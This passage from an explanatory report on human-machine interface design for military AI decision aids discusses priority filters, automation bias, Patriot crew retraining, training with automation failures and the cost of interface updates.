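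The first round eliminated several attractive ideas. Rotating marks around important targets were tiring to watch, and blurring everything else removed too much detail. Another design had several windows, each of which could switch to a new target or area by itself. It worked when only one window changed at a time, but participants became confused when two changed together and lost track completely when three did. Putting several AI applications on one screen could cause the same problem.

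Participants' speeds did not differ enough to choose between the four ways of marking priority targets, so Hallenberg and Palmgren relied on participants' comments. They chose the simplest version, which enlarged priority symbols and faded the rest, and then increased the contrast. Six people tested it on a map with 150 symbols. Every ten seconds, black rings appeared around five symbols, and participants had to click on all five. The filter highlighted three of the five and faded the other two, to imitate an AI that leaves out some of what matters.

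To raise the workload, participants also listened to a series of letters and had to notice when a letter matched the one before it, or the one two before it.

| Memory task | Scored higher with the filter | Scored higher without it | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| One letter back | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two letters back | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Hallenberg and Palmgren conclude that the filter helps under high workload, but the evidence is weak, because a split of four to one or wider would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The result for individual symbols is more convincing. In a one-minute run, the filter highlighted 18 of the 30 ringed symbols and faded the other 12. Under added workload, nobody missed a highlighted ringed symbol, but the faded ones were harder to find than on the ordinary map. A filter can therefore raise the total score while making operators worse at finding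 the threats that the AI has overlooked.

The screen also did not adapt during the test, as the filter stayed on or off for a whole run. An adaptive screen would fade symbols just as the operator became busy, and that change might confuse the operator.

### Liking a screen and working well with it

Without the memory task, four of the six people in the Swedish test scored higher with the filter, but none of the six felt more in control with it. Their ratings of their own work were also unreliable. When the memory task became harder, one participant scored the same on it but rated that performance 70 per cent lower.

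Crews' reactions also surprised the TADMUS designers. Rummel had shown officers several versions of a window that compared an aircraft's speed and altitude with those of known types, and asked which they liked best. When crews later used such a window under pressure, they did not like it much or use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the revised display. People judging a window on its own cannot easily predict whether they will look at it during an attack.

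Users sometimes prefer the design they perform better with. In the Navy's dimming experiment, nearly all the users preferred the version that made them faster. Designers need to know what users like, because operators may switch off a feature that makes them feel out of control. But if users prefer a design they perform worse with, designers should choose the one that gives better performance and use the objections to guide the next revision. The Swedish participants wanted to know the reasons for the AI's priorities and to be able to override them, and a designer could provide both without removing the filter.

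### Retraining Patriot crews

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Army asked the psychologist John Hawley for help. He later summarised the work in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In his view, crews trusted the system too readily partly because they trained largely on routine drills that taught them to carry out a fixed sequence quickly. They had little practice with ambiguous tracks or with deciding when the system might be wrong.

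Hawley recommended redesigning the system to give operators a real part in decisions, and changing the training to give them the expertise this requires. That expertise takes much longer to acquire than a set of procedures. He argued that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, because the crew can't tell when to intervene. His argument contradicts the common hope that automation will reduce the need for training.

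The argument is persuasive, but it rests on an experienced observer's judgement rather than a controlled comparison. Wrongful shootdowns are too rare for the combat record to show whether retraining worked. Suppose that, without retraining, another war would produce two on average, the same risk as in 2003. The chance of none would be 14 per cent if retraining had no effect and 37 per cent if it halved the risk. One war without a wrongful shootdown would therefore be weak evidence that the training worked. Instructors could find out much sooner in simulators, by giving trained and untrained crews the same false "missile" labels and counting how many each group rejected.

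### Meeting failures before relying on the machine

In a laboratory study, *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the software make occasional mistakes during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen mistakes later checked significantly more of the relevant data before accepting a diagnosis. But they still did not check everything they needed to, and the training did not remove the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

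The kind of failure people see in training also matters. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar task. The automation worked perfectly for one group, sometimes gave the wrong diagnosis for another, and sometimes missed faults for the third. A week later, all three groups faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the automation could miss faults, but apparently not that its diagnoses could be wrong.

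The groups left training with different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. This is discouraging, though there is little other evidence on how long the effects of such training last. The finding also concerns trust rather than checking, and the participants were not professional operators who could refresh their skills every month.

Training that warns people about automation bias also has mixed effects. In an experiment with simulated flights, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that it reduced how often people followed a wrong instruction from the automation, but not how often they missed events when the automation gave no alert. Working in pairs did not reduce either type of error.

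An air defence crew would need to practise with several kinds of failure, including an airliner labelled as hostile, an attacker that triggers no alert and a symbol that still shows an aircraft's old position. Instructors would have to repeat the exercise, probably at irregular intervals so that crews could not predict it. They should also include many correct alerts, because a crew that sees only failures may learn to ignore the system when it warns of a real missile, which is as dangerous as trusting it too much.

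### Can training make up for a bad screen?

Commanders often have to rely on training, because they can start a course next week but may wait years for new software. Training can help crews cope with a poor display. A crew can learn to read altitude aloud twice before reporting a descent, or to ask what evidence supports a label. The trained TADMUS teams exchanged information better, even though most of their members had ordinary displays.

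But training does not give people a larger memory. The officers in the first TADMUS tests were experienced, and they still confused track numbers and forgot whether aircraft were climbing. When the altitude history is on the screen, nobody has to remember it. People also forget their training over time and take it with them when they leave, whereas a corrected screen helps every new operator from the first day. And training could not have enabled soldiers to recognise JBC-P's false Maydays on sight.

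A good screen can't replace training. An operator who sees the evidence against a label still needs the knowledge to weigh it and the confidence to reject the label. If the screen requires operators to remember a number, notice a tiny difference or compare two windows that are far apart, changing the screen is better than training them to cope with it. If they can see the evidence but don't know what it means, they need training.

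### Do frequent updates undo learned skill?

Developers who fix a confusing label within a day may also move a button that soldiers have learned to find without looking. The strongest evidence that such a move can do harm comes from a laboratory experiment by Shiffrin and Schneider (1977). Participants searched for letters from one set among letters from another, and after 2,100 trials they were fast and accurate. The researchers then swapped the sets, so that the old targets became distractors. Performance fell below its level at the start of the experiment and took nearly 1,000 trials to return to that level.

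An operator who performs a similar search 50 times a day would need about 20 days to complete 1,000 trials. Real recovery might well be faster, since a soldier can read a notice about the change and few updates completely reverse a symbol's meaning. Still, the experiment shows that the worst update is one that gives an old colour or button a new meaning, because a well-practised habit then produces a mistake. Adding an application leaves existing habits intact, and moving the Mayday button slows operators for a while.

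Letting users arrange their own screens can also leave them with an unfamiliar layout when they change stations. The TADMUS officers asked for display areas that they could customise, and crews can drag the windows of the Warfighter Machine Interface wherever they like. This suits a soldier who always uses the same station. But any station can log in to any vehicle in the platoon, so a soldier who takes over from a wounded colleague may have to use that colleague's layout with little time to adjust. Keeping alerts, weapons controls and messages in the same place on every screen, while letting users arrange the rest, would avoid most of this difficulty.

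Developers could fix dangerous faults and change code that operators don't see at any time, but save layout changes for a few fixed dates a year, with time for crews to practise before they go on watch. To measure how an update affects operators, the software could record how long they take to find a function and how often they press the wrong button in the week before the update, on the day of the update and a month later. If operators are still slower after a month, the new layout is probably worse. When the slowdown lasts only two days, the main precaution is to avoid releasing the update just before an operation.
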